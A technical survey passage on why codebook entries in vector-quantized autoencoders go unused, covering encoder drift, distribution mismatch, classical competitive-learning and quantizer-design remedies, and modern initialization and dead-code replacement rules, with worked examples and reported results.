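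The earlier explanation already included mismatch. Huh and colleagues ran a similar toy experiment in which the code vectors were centred on (−1, −1) and the outputs, which did not drift, on (0, 0). After 20 codebook updates, more than 90% of the code vectors had not moved. Fang and colleagues add the claim that aligning the distributions is the right goal in itself. They plotted 1,000 of the 8,192 code vectors from image models trained on faces, and in both the plain and the moving-average versions, most were clustered near zero, where they were of little use. Such a plot shows a mismatch at the end of training, but it cannot show whether the encoder left those codes behind or never reached them.

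### Deterministic assignment

A third explanation blames the rule that always selects the nearest code. Huh and colleagues attribute this view to Takida and colleagues, whose 2022 paper *SQ-VAE* proposed selecting codes at random, with closer codes more likely:

P(select j) ∝ exp(−‖z − e_j‖² / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random code selection is, and training usually lowers τ until selection is almost deterministic. On this view, a code near the encoder's outputs should stay in use whether or not the encoder drifts, because it is occasionally selected and moves closer to them.

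How much this helps depends on distance and temperature. Just after the shift in the example, the output at 1.6 would select A with a probability of about 5% if τ were 1, but only about 3 in 100 billion if τ were 0.1. Random selection can therefore bring back a code that is only slightly farther from an output than the nearest code, but a distant code needs a high temperature.

Huh and colleagues' results do not support deterministic selection as the main cause in general. In their ResNet18 with randomly initialised code vectors, random selection raised the share of active codes only from 6.8% to 16.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, SQ-VAE reached a perplexity of 769, compared with 14 for a plain VQ-VAE, but Gumbel-VQVAE, which also samples its codes, reached only 20. SQ-VAE's training objective also rewards diverse code use, so randomness may not explain all of its advantage.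 Huh and colleagues add that SQ-VAE collapses easily if the temperature falls too fast, as one would expect if sampling works by giving distant codes a chance of being selected.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions for cases where only one of the suspected causes is present. If drift were the only cause, a stationary encoder would leave no dead codes. If an initial mismatch were the only cause, a codebook initialized by k-means would stay in use. If drift were sufficient, helping unselected codes move would make no difference. The table compares five results that test these predictions. The last two come from an ImageNet experiment in *NSVQ* with 65,536 codes. The second of these runs added the loss term for unselected codes but not the replacement rule.

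| Experiment | Codes match outputs at start | Encoder moves | Unselected codes move | Codes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks far apart, Fang and colleagues | No | No | No | 2% |
| Disks aligned, Fang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 100% |
| First steps of ResNet18, Huh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Fell from 100% towards 1% |
| Plain quantizer, *NSVQ* | Not stated | Yes | No | 1.4% |
| Added loss term, *NSVQ* | Not stated | Yes | Yes | 99.1% |

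The separated disks show that codes can be dead without any drift, so Lu and colleagues go too far in calling the moving encoder the fundamental cause. They prove that the usual update converges to a k-means solution when the encoder is frozen, but the update can also stop at a codebook with dead codes, because a code with an empty region has a zero gradient wherever it lies. The ResNet18 run shows that a good initial match does not last if the encoder moves quickly. The ImageNet runs show that an encoder can keep learning without killing many codes, as long as the unselected codes also receive updates.

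Successful remedies are less informative about the cause because most change several things at once. Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between the two distributions and report utilization close to 100%. But the penalty depends on the mean and covariance of all the code vectors, so it also sends a gradient to unselected vectors. The same is true of the shared shift and scale that Huh and colleagues apply to the whole codebook. Either remedy could work by correcting the mismatch, ending the sparse updates, or both.

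The three explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. Drift or a badly placed initial codebook can cause a mismatch between the codes and the encoder's outputs. The mismatch leaves some codes in regions without outputs. Because the quantizer selects only the code nearest each output, these codes receive no gradient and cannot correct the mismatch themselves. The explanations do differ in when intervention is needed. If the only problem is a bad start, placing the code vectors well once should be enough, but with drift, the codebook must keep following the encoder for as long as the encoder is learning.

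## Units that never win in competitive learning and classical quantizer design

When the encoder is frozen, training a codebook is a problem researchers have studied since the 1970s. Neural network modellers called it competitive learning, and communications engineers called it quantizer design. Both groups found that some code vectors could end up representing no inputs, and several of their remedies reappear in work on deep codebooks.

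### The unit that never wins

In competitive learning, the units of a layer compete for each input, and only the winner learns. A unit corresponds to a code, and its weights correspond to the code vector. In the version that Rumelhart and Zipser (1985) studied in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning*, each unit has positive weights that add up to 1. The unit that responds most strongly wins and moves a fraction g of the way towards the input:

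e ← e + g(x − e)

Here x is the input pattern, scaled so that its entries also add up to 1. The losing units' weights do not change. Apart from the scaling, the codebook loss in a VQ-VAE produces the same update.

Grossberg (1976), in *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding*, had already analysed a very similar system. Rumelhart and Zipser credit him with proving that its classification becomes perfectly stable if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units. A stable classification can still include idle units, because a unit that never wins does not change.

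Rumelhart and Zipser encountered units that never win when they switched their inputs from pairs of neighbouring grid points to letters. Every point on the first grid belonged to some pair, but many points on the 7 by 14 letter grid were not used by any letter. A unit could by chance start with most of its weight on those unused points, lose every competition and never learn. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991) call such units dead in their textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*.

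One of Rumelhart and Zipser's two remedies was leaky learning, in which the losing units also move towards the input, at about a tenth of the winner's rate. An idle unit then moves slowly towards the average input until it starts to win.

The leak also affects units that are doing well. DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, objected that it pulls the final regions towards the average of all the inputs. The size of this pull depends on the number of units. Suppose that K units win equally often and that the losing rate is r times the winning rate. When a unit settles, the inputs it loses account for this share of its position:

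(K − 1)r / (1 + (K − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, the share is 9% for two units and 91% for 100. Rumelhart and Zipser used two or four units in their letter experiments, so leaky learning could do only limited harm. In a codebook of 1,024 codes, the losing rate would have to be about one ten-thousandth of the winning rate to keep the share below 10%, and an idle code would hardly move.

The other remedy was to adjust each unit's sensitivity by lowering its threshold when it loses and raising it when it wins. Rumelhart and Zipser picture this as a circle around the code vector that grows with every loss, and the unit whose circle is closest to the input wins. If a unit keeps losing, its circle eventually reaches an input, however far away the unit is. Rumelhart and Zipser got similar results with both remedies but warned that changing thresholds could distort the competition.

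### The conscience mechanism

Thresholds that simply rise and fall have no target. DeSieno gave them one, which was that each of K units should win a share 1/K of the contests. For each input x, the method has four steps:

1. Find the unit nearest to x. Set y to 1 for that unit and to 0 for the others.
2. Update each unit's running share of wins: pᵢ ← pᵢ + B(yᵢ − pᵢ).
3. Compute each unit's bias: bᵢ = C(1/K − pᵢ).
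4. Find the unit with the smallest ‖x − eᵢ‖² − bᵢ, and move only that one: eᵢ ← eᵢ + A(x − eᵢ).

A unit that wins too often gets a negative bias, which increases its effective distance from every input. DeSieno described such a unit as feeling guilty, so the method is called "conscience". The running share counts only wins in step 1, which ignores the bias, so an idle unit keeps its advantage until it can win without the bias.

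The constant C sets how far away an idle unit can be and still win, and B sets how soon. DeSieno used C = 10 and B = 0.0001. If all units start with the same running share and one of them wins every contest in step 1, its bias falls relative to the others' by about CB = 0.001 per input. An idle unit whose squared distance exceeds the winner's by 0.09 therefore gets its first update after about 90 inputs. Because the bias adds to a squared distance, C has to match the scale of the data.

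DeSieno tested the conscience mechanism on 15 units and one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0. With a learning rate of 0.03, ordinary competitive learning had not spread the units properly after 32,000 inputs, whereas the conscience mechanism gave them roughly equal shares of the inputs within 3,200. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.10, several units never won under ordinary competitive learning.

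In a harder test, no inputs fell between 0.2 and 0.4. Under ordinary learning, one unit crossed the gap and then won every input on the far side, because no other unit was close enough to compete. With the conscience mechanism, multiple units shared the inputs on the far side.

In these tests, all 15 units started at 0.5, far from most of the inputs, which makes ordinary competitive learning unusually difficult. The gap test is more informative for codebooks because a single code that reaches a separate cluster of encoder outputs can capture the whole cluster while codes elsewhere go unused. But the method aimed for equal use, which need not give the smallest quantization error. Fritzke (1997), in *Other Methods*, classes it as entropy maximization because of that aim.

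### Frequency-sensitive competitive learning

Ahalt and colleagues published a simpler handicap in 1990. Each unit keeps a count nᵢ of its wins, starting at 1, and the unit with the smallest product

nᵢ‖x − eᵢ‖²

wins the input, moves towards it and adds 1 to its count.

Suppose that unit A starts at 1 and unit B at 4, that the inputs alternate between 2 and 0, and that the winner moves halfway to the input. Without the counts, A would win every time and end up swinging between about 0.67 and 1.33. B would never win, because it is 2 away from the nearest input. With the counts, B wins at the third step:

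| Step | Input | A's score | B's score | Winner | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | A | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 | 1 × 16 = 16 | A | 0.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 1.56 = 4.69 | 1 × 4 = 4 | B | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 × 0.56 = 1.69 | 2 × 9 = 18 | A | 0.375 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 × 2.64 = 10.56 | 2 × 1 = 2 | B | 0.375 | 2.5 |

By step 5, B no longer needs the handicap, because it is 1 away from the input and A is 1.625 away.

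Multiplying the distance removes the need for a constant like C, since only the ratio of distances matters. An idle unit that is r times as far from an input as the current winner gets that input once the winner has won more than r² times. This can take a long time in a large codebook. If 16,384 units share the wins evenly and an idle unit is ten times as far from the inputs as the winners are, the 16,384 units need about 1.6 million inputs to reach 100 wins each. Watkins and Tummala report in *Multiple Stage Vector Quantization Using Competitive Learning* that frequency-sensitive learning takes much less computation than the standard design algorithm for small codebooks but an excessive amount of training for large ones.

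Hertz and colleagues, citing Ahalt and colleagues, considered the conscience approach the best method then available for data compression.

### Moving the winner's neighbours

Kohonen's self-organizing map also updates losers, but only those near the winner. The designer places the units on a grid, usually a flat one, and this grid stays the same whatever happens to the code vectors. When unit w wins, every unit i moves according to

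eᵢ ← eᵢ + η h(i, w)(x − eᵢ), with h(i, w) = exp(−g(i, w)² / 2σ²)

where g(i, w) is the distance between the two units on the grid and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a unit next to the winner moves at 61% of the winner's rate and a unit two places away at 14%. A unit that never wins can therefore travel with a neighbour that does. During training, σ shrinks until only the winner moves, so the pull towards other units' inputs fades, which it does not do in leaky learning with a fixed leak.

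The grid can also create idle units. If three units lie in a row and the outer two represent distant clusters, updates pull the middle unit toward both, and it can settle in the empty space between them. Once σ has shrunk, no update moves it out.

*Neural gas*, which Martinetz and Schulten introduced in 1991, does without a grid, whereas Kohonen's map needs one that the designer fixes in advance, as *Topological Gradient-based Competitive Learning* (2020) points out. For each input, neural gas ranks the units by distance and moves each one according to its rank:

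eᵢ ← eᵢ + η exp(−kᵢ / λ)(x − eᵢ)

The nearest unit has rank k = 0, the next has rank 1, and so on, while λ has the same role as σ and also shrinks. The rate depends on a unit's rank, not its distance. In the earlier example of three codes on a line, the dead code A ranked third for every shifted output. With λ = 1, it would have moved at 14% of the winner's rate even if it had been a thousand times farther away.

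In a large codebook, neural gas helps dead codes mainly at the start of training, while λ is large. A dead code that ranks last of 1,024 gets a useful update only while λ is in the hundreds, and at that setting hundreds of other codes also move towards the same input.

### Empty cells in quantizer design

Engineers who built quantizers for speech and images usually had their training data in advance. Claude Shannon's theory implied that coding whole vectors could always beat coding single numbers, but Gray (1984) noted that it did not show how to design the quantizers. *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design* (Linde, Buzo and Gray, 1980) introduced a design method that works from a known probability model or a long training sequence. This method, called the LBG algorithm, assigns each training vector to its nearest code vector. It then moves each code vector to the mean of its cell, which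 is the set of training vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the error barely falls.

The error cannot rise at either step, but a cell can become empty even if every code had data at the start. Suppose the training data is the numbers 5, 6, 16 and 17, and the three code vectors start at 0, 11 and 22.

| Stage | Code vectors | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
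| Start | 0, 11, 22 | 5 | 6, 16 | 17 |
| After one update | 5, 11, 17 | 5, 6 | Empty | 16, 17 |
| Settled | 5.5, 11, 16.5 | 5, 6 | Empty | 16, 17 |

The second code loses both of its numbers because the outer codes move closer to them. A working code can therefore lose its data even without encoder drift. The mean of an empty cell would be zero divided by zero, so any implementation needs a rule for empty cells. Leaving the code vector in place avoids the division but keeps the code dead. The mean squared error here settles at 0.25, although using all three codes could reduce it to 0.125.

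The algorithm's usual starting procedure makes such cases less likely. It begins with one code vector at the mean of all the data, replaces it with two slightly separated copies, e + ε and e − ε, and runs the loop. It then keeps splitting every code vector this way, doubling the codebook each time, until it reaches the planned size. The boundary between two copies passes through the mean of the cell they came from. Unless all the vectors in the cell lie on that boundary, some are on each side, so for a small enough ε both copies start with data. On the four numbers above, the first split leads to code vectors at 5.5 and 16.5, and the second puts one code vector on each number.

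A later pass of the loop can still empty a cell after splitting. However, in *On the splitting method for vector quantization codebook generation*, Franti, Kaukoranta and Nevalainen (1997) found that an improved version of splitting outperformed the loop itself. Their best variant divided clusters along the principal axis, the direction in which the vectors vary most.

### Relocation and better seeding

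A codebook that has settled badly can also escape by a jump. Fritzke (1997), in *The LBG-U Method for Vector Quantization*, runs the LBG algorithm until it converges, then moves the least useful code vector somewhere else and runs the algorithm again. The utility of a code is the amount by which the total error would rise without it:

Uᵢ = Σ (‖x − e′(x)‖² − ‖x − eᵢ‖²)

The sum is over the training vectors in the code's cell, and e′(x) is the second-nearest code vector to x. The new position is next to the code vector whose cell contributes the most error.

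In the settled example, the idle code at 11 has a utility of 0. The other two cells contribute equal error, so LBG-U could move the idle code to 16.6, next to the code at 16.5. The boundary between these two codes then separates the numbers 16 and 17, and the code vectors settle at 5.5, 16 and 17. The error drops to 0.125. The next move would take one of the codes at 16 and 17 to the other pair, which would leave the error unchanged, so the method stops. It always stops after a finite number of runs because it keeps a change only if the error falls.

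Utility also detects duplicate codes, which usage counts do not detect. If two code vectors are nearly identical, removing either one barely raises the error, no matter how many inputs select it.

*Growing Neural Gas*, another of Fritzke's methods, avoids having a pool of idle units by starting with very few units and inserting each new one near the unit that has accumulated the most error.

Starting positions matter in all of these methods. Bezdek, Pal and Tsao, in *Two Generalizations of Kohonen Clustering*, list heavy dependence on starting positions among the major problems of competitive clustering, particularly when centres start outside the region that the data spans. Hertz and colleagues recommend starting each code vector on a randomly chosen training vector, which keeps it inside that region. But random choice favours crowded regions. If a cluster contains 1% of the data, 16 random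 picks miss it 85% of the time.

The k-means++ method, which Arthur and Vassilvitskii published in 2007, corrects for this. It picks the first code vector at random from the data and picks each later one with probability

P(x) ∝ D(x)²

where D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest code vector already chosen. If the cluster with 1% of the data is ten times as far from the chosen code vectors as the rest of the data, the next pick lands in it about half the time. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected error of the starting codebook is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the lowest possible error. For 1,024 codes, this factor is about 71, so the guarantee is loose, but the usual loop then reduces the error further.

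### The assumption of fixed data

These remedies follow four principles, and all of them lose some of their force when an encoder is learning at the same time:

| Principle | Methods | How an idle code comes back | Difficulty with a moving encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handicap frequent winners | Adjustable sensitivity, conscience, frequency-sensitive learning | It can win from farther away | Win counts describe earlier encoder outputs |
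| Update losers too | Leaky learning, self-organizing map, neural gas | It moves towards inputs that it lost | It can trail far behind, and neighbourhoods shrink over time |
| Relocate idle units | LBG-U | It jumps to a cell with a large error | The codebook never converges, so the moment to relocate is unclear |
| Seed from data | Random samples, splitting, k-means++ | It starts near data | The outputs can leave the starting positions |

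The classical methods assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and encoder drift breaks this assumption. LBG's guarantee that the error never rises holds only for a fixed set of vectors, so it does not apply once the encoder changes them.

Drift affects the four principles unequally. Seeding acts once, so it cannot help codes that lose their outputs later, as most did in Huh and colleagues' ResNet18 run. Updating losing codes acts at every step but may be too slow. If the outputs move by v per step and an idle code moves a fraction g of the way towards their mean at each step, the code eventually trails the mean by v/g. With v = 0.006, g = 0.001 and neighbouring codes 1 apart, this lag is six times the spacing between codes.

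Lowering the learning rate over time, the usual way to make competitive learning settle, can make the problem of dead units worse. Hertz and colleagues recommend it because it lets the code vectors stop moving, but they note that the network can then no longer react to new data. Grossberg called this tradeoff the stability-plasticity dilemma. For the same reason, Hertz and colleagues accept that dead units may be desirable if different inputs might arrive later. Carpenter and Grossberg's adaptive resonance networks are designed to hold units in reserve and commit one only when an input is not similar enough to any stored pattern.

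One classical remedy moves the data on purpose. In a method that Hecht-Nielsen proposed in 1987, all code vectors start at the same point v, and the network receives

αx + (1 − α)v

in place of x. At α = 0, every input coincides with the code vectors. As α rises to 1, the inputs spread out to their true positions and draw the code vectors along with them. The schedule for α sets the speed of the inputs directly, whereas in a vector-quantized network that speed depends on the encoder's gradients and learning rate.

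## Starting codes from data and replacing dead ones

The simplest remedies for dead codes adapt two classical methods, initializing the code vectors from data and moving idle ones to where the data is. Neither changes the network or the loss, so a practitioner can add both to an existing VQ-VAE with a few lines of code. Initialization happens once, usually before the encoder has learned anything, while replacement continues during training and can adjust to changes in the encoder's outputs.

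### How a random start kills codes

Random initialization places the code vectors on a scale unrelated to that of the encoder's outputs. Suppose the outputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in one dimension, and 1,024 code vectors are drawn evenly from −100 to 100. Only about ten of them fall within the range of the outputs, and nearly all the others are dead from the first step. With the same ranges in two dimensions, the expected number within range is 0.1, so every output is assigned to one of the few codes that happen to lie closest.

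In many dimensions, the length of a code vector can decide the contest. The squared distance from an output z to a code vector e_j is

‖z‖² − 2z·e_j + ‖e_j‖²

The first term is the same for every code. Suppose all coordinates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation σ for the outputs and s for the code vectors. Then the standard deviation of ‖e_j‖² across codes is s/(√2σ) times that of 2z·e_j, or about seven times when s = 10σ. Every output is then closest to one of the same few short code vectors, almost regardless of its direction.

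Too small an initial scale does less harm than too large a one. If the code vectors on the line start between −0.01 and 0.01, the two outermost codes take about 99% of the outputs at first. But as they move outward, the codes behind them gain larger regions and follow. In Fang and colleagues' disk experiment, a codebook that was too wide also lost far more of its utilization than one that was too narrow.

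The initial codebook can have the wrong centre as well as the wrong scale. Huh and colleagues give the example of a quantizer placed after a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so code vectors in the negative half of the space would never be selected. They compared several standard ways of initializing a codebook and found that the initial quantization error strongly indicated how many codes would be lost by the end.

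### K-means on encoder outputs

Running k-means on the encoder's outputs gets both the scale and the centre right. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021), in *SoundStream*, did this for an audio codec with a stack of residual codebooks. In such a network, the procedure is:

1. Run the encoder on training data and collect its outputs without updating any weights.
2. Run k-means on them with K clusters, preferably seeded by k-means++.
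3. Copy the K cluster means into the codebook. If the codebook trains by moving average, set each code's count N to its expected assignments per batch and its sum m to N times the cluster mean.
4. For the next codebook in the stack, subtract the selected code vectors from the outputs and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remainders.

Zeghidour and colleagues ran k-means on only the first training batch. Their encoder produces 75 outputs per second of audio, so with 1,024 codes a batch must contain at least 14 seconds to provide even one output per code. One is too few, because the average squared distance between the mean of n outputs and the true centre of their cluster is 1/n of the cluster's variance. That is 25% of the variance with four outputs per code and 2.5% with 40. A codebook of 65,536 codes would need 2.6 million outputs to have 40 per code, or 10,240 images at 256 outputs each. Large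 codebooks therefore justify collecting a larger sample than the first batch, and it should come from many different inputs because neighbouring outputs resemble each other.

*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* uses a version that takes less compute, copying encoder outputs from randomly selected training samples directly into the codebook. This also matches the scale and centre of the outputs, but it puts most codes in crowded regions. If a batch has fewer outputs than the codebook has codes, an implementation has to fill the remaining entries. *vq base* (2023), anonymous research code, repeats the outputs and adds slight noise, so training starts with clusters of near-duplicate codes.

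K-means fits the initial codebook to an encoder that is about to change, so the fit may not last, however large the sample. The ResNet18 run and *NSVQ*'s test with an already trained autoencoder both showed this.

### Replacing a code step by step

Replacement takes over where the starting positions fail. Most versions do the following after each training step:

1. Update a usage statistic for every code.
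2. Mark the codes whose statistic has crossed a threshold.
3. Draw an encoder output from the current batch for each marked code and write it into the codebook, outside the gradient computation.
4. Reset the usage statistic and anything else that the optimizer stores for that code.

In the example of three codes on a line, the outputs were at 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. Code A was dead at 0, B had settled at 1.6 and C at 3.1. If A moves to 2.6, C settles at 3.6, and if A moves to 3.6, C settles at 2.6. Either way, the error falls from 0.17 to zero. But if A moves to 1.6, it lands on B. Ties usually go to the lower index, so A takes B's only output and B becomes the dead code. Moving A to an output chosen uniformly at random therefore works two times out of three. The squared-distance sampling of k-means++ would never pick 1.6, because B is already there.

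Duplicates also arise when two dead codes are reset to the same output. With 1,000 dead codes and 4,096 outputs in the batch, sampling with replacement would give about 113 codes a vector already assigned to another code. *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* avoids this by sampling without replacement.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong in a codebook trained by moving average. The code vector there is the ratio m/N, so overwriting the vector alone has almost no lasting effect. Suppose a dead code has N = 0.5, and after its move three outputs near the new position select it. With a decay rate of 0.99, N becomes 0.495 + 0.03 = 0.525, and 94% of the new ratio still comes from the old vector. The update therefore moves the code most of the way back to its old position. Setting m to N times the new vector at the moment of replacement prevents this.

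The usage count also needs a new value. *Memory Bank Compression* sets it to the mean usage over all codes, which gives the new code time to attract inputs. If the mean is four times the threshold and the decay rate is 0.99, a code that attracts no inputs lasts about 138 batches before the rule marks it again. If the mean is below the threshold, the rule marks the code again immediately.

*vq base* does not change the count or the sum when it restarts a code, so a code below the threshold gets a new random position at every step until its smoothed count reaches the threshold. With the code's default decay rate of 0.25 and threshold of 1, two assignments in one batch are enough. With a decay rate of 0.99, a code that was assigned four outputs per batch would need 29 batches. It would then jump to the average of all the outputs assigned to it at 29 different positions, which is probably near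 the middle of the data.

Codebooks trained by gradient descent have a similar problem with Adam, a common optimizer that divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Clearing both averages for a replaced code late in training makes its steps too large. With Adam's usual settings, the first step is 3.2 times the normal size, and if the gradient keeps its direction, the steps grow to more than six times the normal size within a dozen updates. Adam has a built-in correction for averages that start at zero, but it depends on a step count that the whole codebook normally shares, so it no longer helps. It is safer to clear the average gradient and set the average square to its mean over the codes in use. Weight decay should be off for the codebook, as it was in Huh and colleagues' experiments, because it shrinks code vectors towards zero even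 when they are not selected.

### The rules compared

Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) introduced random restarts in *Jukebox*, a music generator with three levels of 2,048 codes each. Zeghidour and colleagues adopted the idea and published a specific decay rate and threshold. The other rules differ in what they count, what they replace dead codes with, and whether they also change codes in use.

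| Rule | When it acts | New code vector | Codes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts (Jukebox) | Mean usage falls below a threshold | Random encoder output from the current batch | Unchanged if above the threshold |
| SoundStream's replacement | Smoothed assignments per batch fall below 2 | Random input to that codebook from the current batch | Unchanged if above the threshold |
| Least recently used | No use for 20 training steps | Random encoder output | Unchanged |
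| Windowed resets (*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential*) | Fewer than 2 assignments in 10 batches | Average of recent encoder outputs | Unchanged if above the threshold |
| Repeated k-means | Every epoch | New cluster mean | All move |
| Anchor updates (CVQ-VAE) | Every step, with a strength that depends on usage | Mixture of old vector and a sampled output | Rare ones move slightly |

The two thresholds of 2 in the table measure different things. SoundStream's smoothed count settles at a code's average assignments per batch, so with 1,024 codes, a batch must contain more than 2,048 outputs, or about 27 seconds of audio, for evenly used codes to stay above the threshold. SoundStream also trains on a random number of its codebooks for each example, so that one model can work at several bitrates. With eight codebooks, only an eighth of the examples reach the last one. If the count includes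 only those examples, the batch would need about 218 seconds of audio for evenly used codes in the last codebook to stay above the threshold. The windowed rule requires two assignments in ten batches, a tenth as much use. In the experiments reported for this rule, which tried thresholds from 1 to 5, a threshold of 2 worked best.

The rules also react at different speeds. The least-recently-used rule replaces any code after 20 idle steps, however often it was used before. With a smoothed count, codes that were used more often take longer to be replaced. Under SoundStream's rule, the count for a code that used to get four assignments per batch falls below the threshold 69 batches after its last use, while the count for one that used to get 40 takes 298 batches.

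Repeated k-means, which Huh and colleagues attribute to Łańcucki and colleagues (2020), guarantees that every code starts each epoch with data assigned to it. But the simple version also moves the codes that were working, so the encoder and decoder have to adjust to a new codebook each time. Huh and colleagues saw large spikes in performance and found that the network could no longer adapt once the learning rate had decayed.

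CVQ-VAE, which Zheng and Vedaldi (2023), in *Online Clustered Codebook*, introduced, has no threshold. It tracks each code's smoothed share of assignments, N_k, and samples an encoder output a_k, called an anchor, for each code. Then it updates

e_k ← (1 − α_k)e_k + α_k a_k

α_k = exp(−10KN_k / (1 − γ) − ε)

where γ is the decay rate, 0.99 by default, and ε is a small constant. The exponent is then about −1,000 times the code's usage relative to an even share. An evenly used code has an α of practically zero. At a thousandth of an even share, α is 0.37, and for a code with no recorded use it is almost 1.

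Zheng and Vedaldi describe this as a running average of outputs across batches and credit the averaging for the method's advantage. The formula only partly supports that description. When α is close to 1, the anchor replaces nearly all of the old vector, so a completely dead code jumps to a new output at every step until it is selected. Averaging matters for rarely used codes, which the other rules either replace outright or leave alone.

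### When the limit is too short

Every rule in the table can remove a code that is rare but useful. Suppose a batch contains 4,096 assignments, the rule replaces a code after 20 batches without use, and one code has a true frequency of 1 in 100,000. The 20 batches contain 81,920 assignments, and if these are independent, the probability that none of them selects the code is

(1 − 1/100,000)^81,920 ≈ e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.44

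The rule therefore has about a 44% chance of replacing the code even though it is in use. The same chance applies again after every use, so the code survives for only about 32 batches on average.

The loss is probably permanent, because the new vector is a random output from the batch and the chance that it comes from the code's old region is again about 1 in 100,000. Over a training run, the rule shifts codes from rare inputs to common ones. Rare content in real data also tends to arrive in bursts, with several patches in one image and then none for a long time, so long gaps are more common than the calculation assumes.

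With the same batch, SoundStream's threshold would always remove this code, since the code averages 0.04 assignments per batch. Under the windowed rule, the code would have fewer than two uses in 94% of windows. CVQ-VAE is gentler: in a codebook of 1,024, its formula would move the code by less than 0.01% per step at the code's average usage, although a long gap between uses would raise that figure.

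In a large codebook, this problem can affect any code. If 65,536 codes share 4,096 assignments per batch evenly, each code has a 29% chance of going unused in any given 20 batches. The 20-step rule would then replace about 1,600 healthy codes per batch. Huh and colleagues found that a limit of 20 steps worked best with 1,024 codes, in networks that supply hundreds of outputs per image. Anyone copying a limit from their paper should convert it from steps into assignments per code.

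A suitable limit follows from the rarest code worth keeping. If its frequency is p, each batch has N assignments and training lasts T batches, the code's expected survival time exceeds the training run when the limit is longer than about

ln(pNT) / pN batches

For p = 1/100,000, N = 4,096 and T = 100,000, the limit is about 200 batches. The drawback is that a code that really has died waits 200 batches, or 0.2% of the run, for a new position. A shorter limit makes more sense early in training, when a fast-changing encoder can kill hundreds of codes in a few steps, and it can be lengthened as the learning rate falls.

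### Signs of bad settings

A replacement count that stays high is the clearest warning, because few codes should need replacing once the encoder is changing slowly. It usually means that the limit is too short for the batch, or that a moving-average codebook keeps returning to its old vectors. Comparing the count with the number expected under perfectly even use, such as the 1,600 per batch above, distinguishes a bad limit from a real loss of codes.

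Loss spikes after resets point to a different fault. Moving an unused code cannot raise the quantization error, because each output's nearest code stays in place and the moved code replaces it only if it is nearer. If the quantization error jumps, the reset rule has moved codes that were in use. If only the reconstruction loss jumps, the decoder is probably receiving vectors that it has not learned to handle.

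Some replaced codes die again within a few hundred steps. The new vector may have come from an unusual output that nothing else resembles, or the encoder's outputs may have shifted since the replacement. Averaging recent outputs reduces the first risk, but the average of outputs from two separate clusters lies in the gap between them. If all dead codes receive the same average, only one of them can be selected. A practitioner can check for repeated deaths by recording the share of replaced codes still in use one full window later.

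Replacement also inflates utilization measured during training, because a code just moved onto an encoder output will almost certainly count as used. The final measurement should therefore be made with replacement off. Preferably, replacement stops some time before training ends, so that the last codes moved can settle while the decoder is still learning.

### What the experiments found

The comparison by Huh and colleagues is the most important baseline for later work, though it dates from 2023 and uses a small codebook. They trained ResNet18 with 1,024 codes to classify ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 100,000 images. They tested each remedy twice, starting once from k-means and once from random code vectors.

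| Remedy | Active codes, k-means start | Accuracy | Active codes, random start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 67.0% | 6.8% | 59.3% |
| Random code selection | 87.8% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| Repeated k-means | 99.2% | 63.7% (67.4%) | 99.0% | 62.7% (68.6%) |
| Least-recently-used replacement | 99.8% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 68.6% |

A k-means start alone raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points over a random start. When dead codes were replaced, the choice of start changed accuracy by only 0.7 points, so replacement largely made up for a poor start. Repeated k-means kept nearly every code active, but its final accuracy was 3.3 points lower than that of a k-means start alone. The paper does not explain the figures in brackets, which are probably the best accuracies during training, before the learning rate fell.

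The 81.4% is hard to reconcile with the run in which usage fell towards 1% within 16 steps of a k-means start. The codes may have recovered later, or the runs may have differed in settings. In a second table in the same paper, ResNet18 with a k-means start and no other remedy has an accuracy of 64.1% and a perplexity of only 32.4, which adds to the doubt. Neither table reports the variation between runs, so a gap of a point or less means little. But replacement helped all three classifiers in the second table, by 4.0 points in ResNet18, 5.8 in a small vision transformer and 7.2 in AlexNet, an older image classifier. The transformer also became much less sensitive to its other settings.

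Zheng and Vedaldi tested whether setting codes from data is needed only at the start of training. They switched a VQ-VAE to cosine distance, then added anchors in the first training batch only, and finally used anchors throughout training. The table gives rFID, where lower is better, on three sets of small images.

| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VQ-VAE | 3.43 | 39.67 | 12.73 |
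| With cosine distance | 3.06 | 35.14 | 11.40 |
| Anchors in the first batch only | 2.78 | 31.10 | 11.92 |
| Anchors throughout training | 2.23 | 26.62 | 9.27 |

Repeated placement helped on all three data sets, while a single placement helped on two and did slight harm on the third. How the anchors were chosen also mattered much less with repeated placement. On CIFAR-10, four sampling methods gave rFIDs from 31.1 to 37.0 with a single placement and from 26.0 to 26.6 with repeated placement. One would expect this if the encoder's outputs soon move away from wherever the codes were first placed.

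The CVQ-VAE paper also compared sources for the vector that replaces a dead code. Copying heavily used code vectors gave an rFID of 41.1 on CIFAR-10, worse than the plain network, while copying encoder outputs, as Jukebox does, gave 29.2. Popular codes already represent their regions, so copies of them add little. CVQ-VAE itself scored 26.6, but it benefited from cosine distance, and the paper does not make clear whether the other methods used it too. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using encoder outputs than for averaging.

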